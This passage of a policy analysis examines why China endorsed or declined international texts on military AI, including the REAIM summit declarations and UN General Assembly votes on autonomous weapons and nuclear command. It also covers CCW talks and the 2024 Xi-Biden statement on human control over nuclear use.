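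South Korea hosted the second summit with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom on 9 and 10 September 2024. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) records that representatives of more than 90 states attended the ministers' session and 61 states supported the Blueprint. Palayer and Bruun later counted 63, which fits the usual pattern of a few governments joining late.

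Roughly 30 countries sent a government representative but did not back the text, according to Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. China was in this minority, along with India and Israel. The hosts did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

China's delegation participated fully in the meeting. Chinese academics also attended at the invitation of South Korea's foreign ministry, and CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, ran its own session with speakers from Peking University, the American AI company Anthropic and the UN's disarmament research institute (CISS, 2024). The Blueprint's final paragraph invites states to join without restriction, so China could still endorse it.

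#### What the Blueprint added

REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024) has 20 paragraphs, five fewer than the Call to Action. The verb "commit" appears in three of them, and each time the endorsers commit to talking or cooperating, whether on measures for responsible use, help for countries with less expertise, or further dialogue. Elsewhere they "affirm", "recognize", "stress" and "encourage". The Blueprint's additions to the Call to Action are new subjects, not firmer commitments.

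The most prominent is in paragraph 5, where the endorsers stress the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction to states or terrorist groups. They also call it "especially crucial" to maintain human control over actions connected with the use of nuclear weapons. The Call to Action has no equivalent of either statement.

The Blueprint also adds a reference to confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and exchanges of information, which make one military less likely to misread another. Its endorsers "encourage the development" of these measures and of measures to reduce risk, but they don't specify any. The Call to Action had gone no further than exchanging good practices.

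The Blueprint, by contrast, added almost nothing on risk assessment. Its introduction refers generally to risks that governments need to identify, assess and address, but the Call to Action had already recognised "the need to assess the risks involved". Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Lee that the Blueprint included laying out what kind of risk assessments states should make. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) likewise describes a document that examines which assessments are necessary, but the text does not specify any. Detailed language on risk assessment came only in 2026.

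RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, identified three points in the Blueprint as potentially important for future norms: human control over nuclear use, legal reviews and data governance. Legal reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it, are a real addition to the 2023 text. China has been a party since 1983 to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires such reviews, so Beijing should not have found it difficult to accept a sentence encouraging states to develop good procedures for them. On data governance, the Blueprint is weaker than the 2023 text. In 2023 the endorsers affirmed that governments should establish adequate data governance from the early design phase, but in 2024 they only acknowledged a need for further discussion.

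Several smaller changes received little press coverage:

- Paragraph 4 names the military uses that may deserve most attention, including AI-enabled weapons, systems that support combat decisions, and cyber and information operations.
- Paragraph 6 calls for strong controls to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI.
- Paragraph 7 adds human rights law to the bodies of law that apply, where the Call to Action had referred generally to international legal obligations.
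- Paragraph 9 extends the language on human involvement to "human judgement and control over the use of force".
- Paragraph 19 acknowledges the US-led Political Declaration among other initiatives.

Two of these could have bothered Beijing. The term "irresponsible actors" is undefined, and China, which is itself under American export controls on advanced chips, might not have wanted to endorse controls on unnamed parties, even though the same paragraph protects equitable access to AI for non-military purposes. The Political Declaration is only mentioned in a long list, alongside UN bodies, but China would still have been endorsing a positive reference to an American text it had declined ten months before.

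Other paragraphs suited China well. The endorsers agreed that work on responsible use should not hamper research and innovation, that discussion should be open and inclusive, and that developing countries need help to take part. They also agreed that governance should be "flexible, balanced, and realistic". Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute told Lee that the Blueprint was "an incremental step forward" and warned that going too fast could put many countries off. The text supports his view that the step was small. This makes China's refusal more informative, because a government has fewer likely reasons to decline an undemanding text than a demanding one.

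#### The nuclear clause and the "ban"

The best-known headline about the summit is from an AFP report carried by Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The headline is misleading, although the report correctly describes the declaration as non-binding. The endorsers called human control crucial but did not prohibit any use of AI, in nuclear forces or anywhere else. The clause on human control is half of one paragraph out of twenty, and governments had to endorse or decline the whole text, so a government's absence from the list of endorsers doesn't show that it opposed paragraph 5. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* makes a similar mistake when it describes the Blueprint as a promise to keep nuclear weapons solely in human control.

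The Blueprint's clause on nuclear weapons is broader than most reports suggest. It calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Executing" covers the launch. "Informing" covers what happens before a decision, which could include software that interprets early-warning data or estimates what an adversary is about to do. AFP's quotation omits these words. A nuclear-armed state could sincerely believe that only a human should decide to launch and still not want to endorse a sentence about the systems that inform that decision. The wording Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on two months later covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

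Just Security's 2026 article states that the nuclear clause was the main reason for China's refusal, but cites no Chinese official or document for this. Some circumstantial evidence supports the claim. The clause was the most conspicuous addition, and India and Israel also declined; India has nuclear weapons, and most experts believe Israel does too. In December 2024, China voted for a UN resolution that, as Palayer and Bruun point out, carried over the spirit of the Blueprint without its reference to weapons of mass destruction. But the United States, France and the United Kingdom all have nuclear weapons and endorsed the Blueprint, so the clause was not unacceptable to nuclear powers as such. The clause may have been enough to keep China out in 2024, but China had already stayed out of the Political Declaration after Washington removed the nuclear sentence from that text.

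#### What China said

The Chinese government has not publicly explained its decision. Its embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment on the day. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript, records a question about the summit from Dragon TV, a Shanghai broadcaster. The reporter noted that China had attended and asked for more details. Mao replied that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation" and set out its principles, which other parties had "well recognized". She said China would remain "open and constructive".

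Neither the question nor the answer mentioned the Blueprint, and no other journalist in the transcript raised it. Fox News' *China opts out international blueprint stop AI race weapons development* (2024) correctly says that Mao gave no reason, but it wrongly describes her as "pressed for details", because the question was a routine invitation to talk about China's contribution.

In *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Reuters and other foreign media of having "hyped" the fact that China did not back the document, but did not dispute that fact. The article also reports a speech by the head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun, a deputy director-general in the foreign ministry's arms control department. Ma urged all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent, to respect each other's security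 concerns, and to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. He also encouraged them to strengthen risk assessment and personnel training. Much of this overlaps with the document China declined to back.

The overlap is greater still in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs document that China submitted to the UN the following April. In it, China argues that humans must always bear final responsibility and that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". It supports compliance with international humanitarian law, respect for human rights, forward-looking risk assessment, and a testing system based on levels of risk. It also wants countries to reduce proliferation risks without hindering peaceful uses of the technology.

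In these statements China recommends most of what the Blueprint contains, including risk assessment, testing, training and the general principle of human control, so it is unlikely to have declined because of those. Unlike the Blueprint, none of the statements mentions nuclear weapons. The April submission does not mention confidence-building measures by name, which the Blueprint includes, though it favours dialogue to improve mutual understanding. It also contains a demand, absent from the Blueprint, that countries refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage" through AI. Beijing aims this demand at the United States, whose officials would hardly have accepted it in Seoul.

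These comparisons can establish only a limited amount. Phrases such as "relevant weapon systems" let China decide which systems it means, and a government keeps more freedom when it recommends a principle in its own words than when it endorses it in a shared text that others can quote back to it.

### The Paris weapons declaration, February 2025

France produced a text on military AI during the Paris summit of February 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the next edition of the SIPRI chapter, identifies it as the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems, adopted on 11 February. It is easy to confuse with the civilian statement that China endorsed at the same summit and with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026.

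China's position on the weapons declaration is unconfirmed. There is no known Chinese statement endorsing or rejecting it, and it is unclear whether France offered it to Beijing. China's signature on the civilian statement does not show that it endorsed the weapons declaration. China's own documents support human control, the principle in the declaration's title, so a confirmed refusal would suggest that Beijing objected to the details or the sponsors rather than to human control itself. Until there is a reliable list of endorsers, the declaration should not count as either signed or declined.

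### A Coruña, February 2026

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, several months later than planned. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed the outcome text on the day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 on 26 February. The undated official list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now has 45 names and does not include China, the United States, India or Israel.

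RSIS correctly reports that China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 text, only the United States endorsed the 2024 text, and neither endorsed the 2026 text. The Reuters report wrongly gives the impression that China endorsed neither of the first two, and other accounts may repeat this error.

REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026) was meant to put the principles of the first two texts into practice, and it is the most detailed of the three. The table compares them on the main points.

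| Subject | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint (2024) | Pathways (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control "especially crucial" | Nothing |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Nothing | Prevent AI from aiding their spread | Nothing |
| Risk assessment | A general need | A general need, in the introduction | Before deployment, with regular updates |
| Confidence-building | Exchange of good practices | Encouragement to develop measures | Voluntary measures, with examples |
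| Legal reviews of weapons | Nothing | Encouragement to develop procedures | "Conduct legal reviews", in line with existing obligations |
| Human role | Responsibility, accountability and oversight | Also judgement and control over the use of force | AI supports human judgement; the degree of involvement depends on context |
| Data | Governance from the design phase | Further discussion | Protection against tampering and theft |
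| China | Endorsed | Declined | Declined |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Declined |

The negotiators dropped the nuclear clause and the reference to weapons of mass destruction. RSIS finds these removals unsurprising because, it argues, nuclear-armed states don't want others to set conditions on their arsenals. But this doesn't explain why three nuclear powers had accepted the clause in Seoul. It is not public who asked for the clause to be removed, or whether the hosts dropped it in the hope of winning over China. An expert commission set up by the Hague summit had gone much further than the Blueprint and recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, but the negotiators left that out too.

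If that was the hope, it failed. China declined the Pathways, the second text without a nuclear clause that it had turned down, after the revised Political Declaration. This is evidence against the view that the clause alone explains China's refusal in Seoul, but it is imperfect evidence because the Pathways explicitly builds on the Blueprint and aims to put "the principles reflected in these documents" into operation. It also commits governments to making their defence industries aware of the principles in all three texts. By endorsing the Pathways, China would have indirectly accepted the Blueprint, including its nuclear clause.

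In other respects the new text was harder to accept than the old one. It invites states to test systems against defined uses and to keep audit trails, with a mechanism for reporting incidents. It encourages each state to name a senior official responsible for military AI. It now gives examples of confidence-building measures, including crisis-communication arrangements, joint exercises and possible visits to facilities. The drafters hedged these heavily, with phrases such as "on a voluntary basis" and "where feasible and consistent with national security". Even so, a government that endorses them can expect other countries to ask what it has done. Dawn reported that Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies.

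China's refusal also stood out less than in 2024, because so many other countries also declined to sign. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. The American position had changed the most. Just Security traces this to the Trump administration, whose January 2026 military AI strategy limits constraints on the technology to "any lawful use" and dismisses "utopian idealism". A change of government is the obvious explanation for the American shift, since the United States had endorsed both earlier texts. China had no comparable change, and its refusal in A Coruña continued the position it took in Seoul.

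#### China's statements in 2026

Li Chijiang, another deputy director-general of the arms control department, led the Chinese delegation in A Coruña. *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, translates the ministry's readout. Li repeated the main points from Seoul and the UN submission: prudence, human control over relevant weapon systems, and a leading role for the UN. He said that China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces, would not enter an arms race and would "maintain policy transparency". The readout gives no reason why China did not join the Pathways text.

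The same article summarises the fullest Chinese explanation of either refusal, a commentary by Jin Liang, a reporter at Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee. Jin argues that China had doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use" and that the text did nothing to offset the advantage of countries that moved early. According to Jin, China also feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance, and wanted to keep room for its own military research and deployment. Jin adds that some provisions might contain ideological bias, but the summary does not identify them.

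This is a journalist's analysis, not a statement of the government's position. It is also inconsistent, since terms too vague to mean anything can hardly constrain China's military. Jin also argues that both powers saw the text as incomplete and of limited value to sign. The point about keeping room for research and deployment is more convincing. It fits Li's statement that China will press on with military AI, and it would apply to both the Blueprint and the Pathways text.

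China's defence ministry has since used the language of human control too. In March 2026 a reporter asked its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, about American forces' use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang criticised the unrestricted militarisation of AI and warned against giving algorithms power over life and death. So the armed forces, which probably have a say in whether China endorses texts like the Blueprint, are willing to defend the principle in public, at least when asked about American conduct.

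## How China votes on AI at the United Nations

When China endorsed REAIM's Call to Action in 2023, it recommended working through the United Nations, and it has taken the same position on civilian AI. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. China can hardly object to the UN as a forum, as it might to a summit hosted by an American ally, so its votes there are a useful test of what it will support.

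China's record differs between civilian and military AI. It has co-sponsored or joined the consensus on the main civilian AI resolutions that passed without a vote. On military AI, it has supported a broad, undemanding text, but it abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025 and appears to have abstained on AI in nuclear command systems. China is not on any known list of states that voted against an AI resolution.

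The General Assembly votes on most of these texts twice, first in one of its main committees and then in the full Assembly, or plenary. All 193 members sit on every main committee. The First Committee handles disarmament and the Second handles economic questions. Totals often differ between the two votes, partly because some delegations miss one. A result such as 164-6-7 means 164 in favour, six against and seven abstentions.

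### What a yes vote commits a state to

Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so a yes vote creates no legal duty, however strong the wording. In December 2025, for example, the Assembly "demanded" human control over nuclear command systems, but the resolution did not legally bind any nuclear power.

The Assembly does have power over the UN's own work. When it votes to set up a scientific panel, request a report from the secretary-general or convene a meeting, the UN carries out the decision. A state voting on a resolution on autonomous weapons may therefore only be voting for or against holding two days of talks.

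Resolutions can also have an indirect legal effect. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a resolution can be evidence that states regard a rule as law, depending on its content and the conditions of its adoption. The court decided that a series of resolutions condemning nuclear weapons was not sufficient evidence, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. A government that worries about a future rule therefore has a reason to abstain even on a resolution that places no obligations on it now. It can also record its reservations in a short statement called an "explanation of vote", so a yes vote with many reservations may reflect weaker support than the vote count alone would indicate.

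### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 without a vote. The UN News report *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) describes it as a US-led text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that would also benefit sustainable development. The British newspaper Morning Star reports 123 co-sponsors, including China.

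The resolution has stronger language on human rights than the Bletchley Declaration. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to people's rights. China endorsed it four months after Bletchley, so human rights language alone does not stop China from endorsing a text. The resolution leaves each government to judge its own compliance, which probably made it easier for China to accept.

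China's own resolution, 78/311, followed on 1 July. It deals with capacity-building, which means helping developing countries build the skills and infrastructure they need to use AI. The South China Morning Post reports that the Assembly adopted it unanimously and that more than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it. China and the United States therefore co-sponsored each other's resolutions, although the evidence for each co-sponsorship is a newspaper report rather than the UN's list of sponsors.

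The Chinese resolution calls for a "free, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment for AI development. That wording could have been a problem for the United States, which was restricting exports of advanced chips to China at the time. Oneindia reports that Fu used the occasion to criticise proposed American limits on investment in Chinese AI and called on the United States to lift its sanctions. However, the resolution names no country and covers only non-military AI. American officials justify their chip controls mainly on military grounds, so they could co-sponsor the resolution without accepting that it applied to those controls.

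These two resolutions are the clearest case of China and the United States co-sponsoring the same AI texts rather than just not objecting to them. They also show that co-sponsorship can commit a government to little, since neither text set a deadline for any government or created a body to check what governments did.

### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, the UN General Assembly decided to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments on how to govern it. After taking nearly a year to agree the details, the Assembly set up both bodies on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It adopted the resolution by consensus, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) from Spain's Foreign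 Ministry, so China did not object, and neither did the United States.

A draft that the UN General Assembly was negotiating in July 2025 limited the resolution, the panel and the dialogue to the non-military domain. China's 2024 resolution had the same limit. This makes it easier for governments with large armed forces to support civilian AI governance at the UN, because nothing they agree to there applies to their weapons programmes.

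The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly had to vote on the panel's 40 members. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved them overwhelmingly over strong American objections. China's vote on the members is unconfirmed. China joined the consensus of August 2025, but this was weaker support than it gave the two resolutions of 2024.

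### The Russian draft of November 2026

Russia then proposed a resolution to review the first year of the panel and the dialogue. The Second Committee approved it in late November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release. Russian reports give 42 abstentions.

The text affirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI. It also stresses technology transfer, digital sovereignty, linguistic diversity and the needs of developing countries, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026) notes that the text again excludes military uses. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that Russia had removed the most contentious provisions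 during the negotiations, and complained that some states would not accept wording about a few companies and countries controlling the technology.

The opponents objected to the process as well as the content. The European Union thought the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital policy process before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. This probably refers to open-source AI, since RAPSI lists excessive attention to open-source technology among the criticisms Russia faced.

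None of these reports mentions China's vote, so it is unconfirmed, but a yes vote is more likely than not. China itself promotes the draft's main themes, and its vice-minister had called at Bletchley for open-source access to AI. But China had also joined the consensus on the two bodies, and it may not have wanted to help Russia turn them into a source of division. Mexico voted yes but still asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. More than 40 countries abstained, so China would not have stood out by abstaining. The plenary was due to consider the draft in December, which gives China a second vote.

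### Military AI, year by year

The Assembly has voted on three military subjects: autonomous weapons, military AI in general, and AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The table gives the plenary result unless it names the committee.

| Year | Subject | Result | States against | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Autonomous weapons (78/241) | 152-4-11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | Abstained |
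| 2024 | Autonomous weapons (79/62) | 161-3-13 in committee | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Unconfirmed, but did not oppose |
| 2024 | AI in the military domain (79/239) | 165-2-6 in committee | North Korea, Russia | Voted yes in plenary |
| 2025 | Autonomous weapons (80/57) | 164-6-7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Abstained |
| 2025 | AI in the military domain (80/58) | 167-5-5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Almost certainly voted yes |
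| 2025 | AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118-9-44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Probably abstained |
| 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 in favour in committee | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

#### Autonomous weapons

Austria has led the resolutions on autonomous weapons. The first, in December 2023, asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and report on them. China abstained and the United States voted yes.

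In July 2024 Fu sounded more positive, saying that China was taking an active part in the negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Oneindia, he also expressed support for a possible Assembly resolution on the subject. The next resolution came up in committee that November. *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, lists 27 co-sponsors, not including China. Whether China voted yes or abstained is unconfirmed. A yes vote would fit Fu's statement, but it would also mean that China went back to abstaining a year later.

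The 2024 resolution set up two days of informal consultations in New York, open to every UN member and to observers such as the International Committee of the Red Cross. Stop Killer Robots complained that a few highly militarised states, which it does not name, had forced the sponsors to narrow the text.

The clearest evidence of China's position is a vote on 1 December 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that China abstained on resolution 80/57, along with Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The resolution was another modest text. It encouraged states to hold further exchanges and called on the parties to the CCW, the weapons convention that hosts the Geneva talks on this subject, to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots points out that the resolution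 neither launched negotiations nor provided for another round of consultations.

The UN library's catalogue lists China and Russia among twelve additional sponsors of the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). This is almost certainly a mistake, and the list was probably meant for another resolution. Russia voted against this one, while China and Nicaragua, another of the twelve, abstained. The catalogue cites the record of the Assembly's 51st meeting for the sponsors, but the vote took place at the 52nd. The list also includes Guatemala, Mexico, the Philippines and Venezuela, which didn't need to be added because they had already sponsored the original draft circulated in October.

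The UN describes its press account of the vote as unofficial, but the total matches the one in the library's entry. The source to cite for the sponsors is the General Assembly's official list of sponsors and roll calls for the 2025 First Committee texts (A/C.1/80/INF/3/Add.1), not the catalogue.

States also voted separately on eleven of the resolution's paragraphs. The disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will gives the totals in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). One paragraph, which affirms that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons, passed by 147 votes to none, with nine abstentions, so China did not vote against it. Three other paragraphs drew 14 or 15 abstentions each, about twice as many as the resolution as a whole, so some governments that voted for the resolution must have had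 doubts about parts of it.

Reaching Critical Will lists China among the states that explained their votes on this resolution. China's position papers suggest that it probably argued that the CCW is the right place for the subject and that the Assembly should not duplicate the CCW's work. That would be a weak objection to this resolution, because in it the Assembly told states to finish their work in the CCW. The reference to future negotiations may have bothered Beijing more, but this is a guess from the wording.

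In October 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution. The only firm detail is the number of supporters, which comes from the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. This total does not show whether China supported the resolution, since similar totals in 2023 and 2025 did not include China.

#### AI in the military domain

The Netherlands and South Korea, the first two hosts of the REAIM summits, also promoted a UN resolution on military AI in general. In 2024 the committee approved it by 165 votes to two, with six abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. China and the United States both voted for it in the plenary that December.

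The United States then changed its position, and in 2025 it voted against a similar text, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American explanation that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. This overstates the resolution, in which the Assembly encouraged states to work on the opportunities and risks of military AI and authorised a three-day meeting in 2026 to exchange views.

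China almost certainly voted yes in the 2025 plenary vote. The UN's account lists all five opponents and all five abstainers, and China is in neither group. China is unlikely to have missed the vote, because it abstained on autonomous weapons at the same meeting. It is also not on Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes on this text, so it seems to have added no reservations.

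China's votes at the UN contrast with its decisions at the summits. It declined the Blueprint in September 2024, then three months later voted for a resolution on the same subject from some of the same governments. It very probably voted for the next version in December 2025, and two months after that it declined the Pathways to Action in A Coruña. Dislike of the Dutch and South Korean sponsors cannot explain this. The UN texts were less detailed, had no nuclear clause and came from a forum where China has always wanted to discuss the subject. Any of these differences could be the reason, and the votes are not enough to tell which.

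#### AI in nuclear command systems

Mexico led resolution 80/23, the Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces). In it, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems, including any that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.

China appears to have abstained. The UN's summary does not list China among the nine states that voted against, but it does not name the 44 that abstained. Egypt's remarks after the committee vote give some further evidence that China did not vote yes. Egypt's delegate praised Mexico for seeking common ground and regretted that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The other four states that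 the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states all voted no, so a yes vote from China would have been an obvious exception for Egypt to mention.

Like the Blueprint's nuclear clause, the demand covers more than the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should control that decision. An abstention would be consistent with China accepting this but not wanting to discuss the systems around the decision.

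But an abstention can have simpler causes. Japan abstained because it thought the text did not properly balance AI's risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted yes but found the text unclear about the specifics of human control and the follow-up work. The United States, Britain and France had all endorsed the Blueprint's nuclear clause but voted against this resolution, so a government can accept human control in one text and reject another text built around it. China's explanation of vote, if it gave one, would be better evidence of its reasons than these comparisons.

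### The CCW talks in Geneva

The Assembly can pass a resolution over the objections of Russia or the United States. The CCW is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and its parties decide by consensus. If one government objects to a report or mandate proposed by the chair, the meeting has to change the text or drop it. In March 2022 Russia would not accept the arrangements for a session on autonomous weapons, so the other delegations could only hold informal discussions.

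Consensus also has an advantage for supporters of regulation. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so a ban that China, Russia and the United States had helped to write would have a better chance of covering the countries most able to build such weapons. But consensus also lets each of them insist on weaker wording. Keeping the subject in the CCW, as China advocates, would keep it in a forum where China has a veto.

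A group of government experts has met under the CCW since 2017. In 2023 the parties told it to work out the elements of an instrument by the end of 2026. They deliberately left the type of instrument open, so it could be a binding protocol or a political declaration.

#### The weapons China would ban

China supported a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons earlier than most major military powers. In a 2016 paper it favoured a binding protocol on their use, like the one on blinding lasers. In April 2018 its delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development or production, so a country could still have built and stored them.

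The effect of such a ban would depend on how it defines lethal autonomous weapons. A 2018 Chinese position paper lists five basic characteristics of these weapons, and a July 2022 working paper uses the same five to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

| Characteristic | Meaning in the Chinese papers | Effect on real weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive or other means to kill | Includes most armed systems |
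| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Could exclude a weapon if a person sets or supervises any part of its task |
| Impossible to terminate | No way to stop the device once it has started | Excludes anything with a working abort command |
| Indiscriminate effect | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Includes mainly weapons that the law of war already prohibits |
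| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Excludes systems with software that stays fixed after deployment |

The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five characteristics. Very few real systems would, because commanders have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop, attacks regardless of the target and changes its own behaviour in unexpected ways.

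The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that China bought in the 1990s, circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives into their source without an operator choosing the particular radar. It is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because it selects and attacks targets without further human action. But China's definition would not cover it, even if nobody could call it back after launch, because it is built to attack only radars and does not learn new abilities in flight.

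The 2022 paper also describes "acceptable" autonomous weapons. These may be highly autonomous, but they must remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the law of war. This is close to the "two-tier" approach that many supporters of a treaty favour, in which states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but China differs on which weapons belong in each tier. A weapon that nobody can suspend and that does not learn fits neither of China's categories, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and the paper does not specify what should happen to it.

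China introduces the five characteristics in its definition with the words "include but not limited to", so the list is open and its negotiators could accept changes. But if a weapon has to meet every item, a longer list would make the banned category even smaller. China may also want agreement on an extreme case first and plan to extend the ban later, though it has not promised this in its papers.

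China's broader position paper on military AI, submitted to the CCW in December 2021, is less specific. It contains most of the principles that China later repeated at the REAIM summits and the UN, including human control over relevant weapon systems, but no test for whether a particular system is under enough control.

#### The mandate of November 2026

In November 2026 the CCW's parties agreed a mandate to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding, so the talks could produce a binding protocol, a political declaration or nothing. The new mandate goes further than the previous one, under which experts worked only on possible elements of an instrument.

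China is a party to the convention and, because decisions require consensus, did not block this one. That is weak evidence of support, and the mandate does not commit China to accept the resulting text. Its delegation's arguments at the meeting are unconfirmed, including whether it pressed for a binding protocol or repeated its five characteristics.

The drafters now have to decide whether a ban applies only to weapons that cannot be stopped, and whether it covers development as well as use. China's published papers would support a treaty that bans only the use of weapons that cannot be stopped. If other governments want a broader ban, they will need China's consent or a different forum.

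## What China has agreed with the United States

In Lima on 16 November 2024, two months after China declined the Blueprint for Action, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a narrower version of the Blueprint's nuclear clause. In 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to a government dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

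No joint text on any of this is public. Each government issued its own account of the meeting, called a readout, and the accounts often differ. A point that both report is therefore much better established than a point only one reports.

### The nuclear statement in Lima, November 2024

Officials from the two governments had already discussed AI at a lower level in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following up an understanding that Biden and Xi had reached near San Francisco the previous November. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by Chinese scholars, describes the agenda as technological risks, global governance and each side's other concerns. No second round took place, and the talks lapsed after Trump returned to office in early 2025.

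Washington had also been asking Beijing for a commitment on nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media, the White House disclosed before the Seoul summit that China had refused to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. Tarun Chhabra, then a technology director at the US National Security Council, said in the summer of 2024 that all countries should sign up to that principle. In July 2024, China broke off bilateral talks on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

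In Lima, Xi agreed with Biden on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as the White House readout put it. This was part of what Washington wanted. The Chinese readout included the same point, and Fudan University repeats it in the same English words. This is the best-documented agreement between the two countries on military AI.

The Blueprint had called for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The table applies both wordings to the steps a government would go through. Neither text gives examples, so the table is based on a plain reading, not an official interpretation.

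| Step | Possible use of AI | Blueprint (declined) | Lima statement (accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack | Interpreting radar and satellite data | Covered, if critical to the decision | Not covered |
| Preparing options | Predicting the enemy's next move, ranking responses | Covered, if critical to the decision | Not covered |
| Deciding | Choosing to use a weapon without a human | Covered | Covered |
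| Passing on the order | Routing or authenticating messages | Covered, if critical to carrying out the decision | Not covered |
| Launching | Controlling the launch sequence | Covered, if critical to carrying out the decision | Not covered, once a human has decided |

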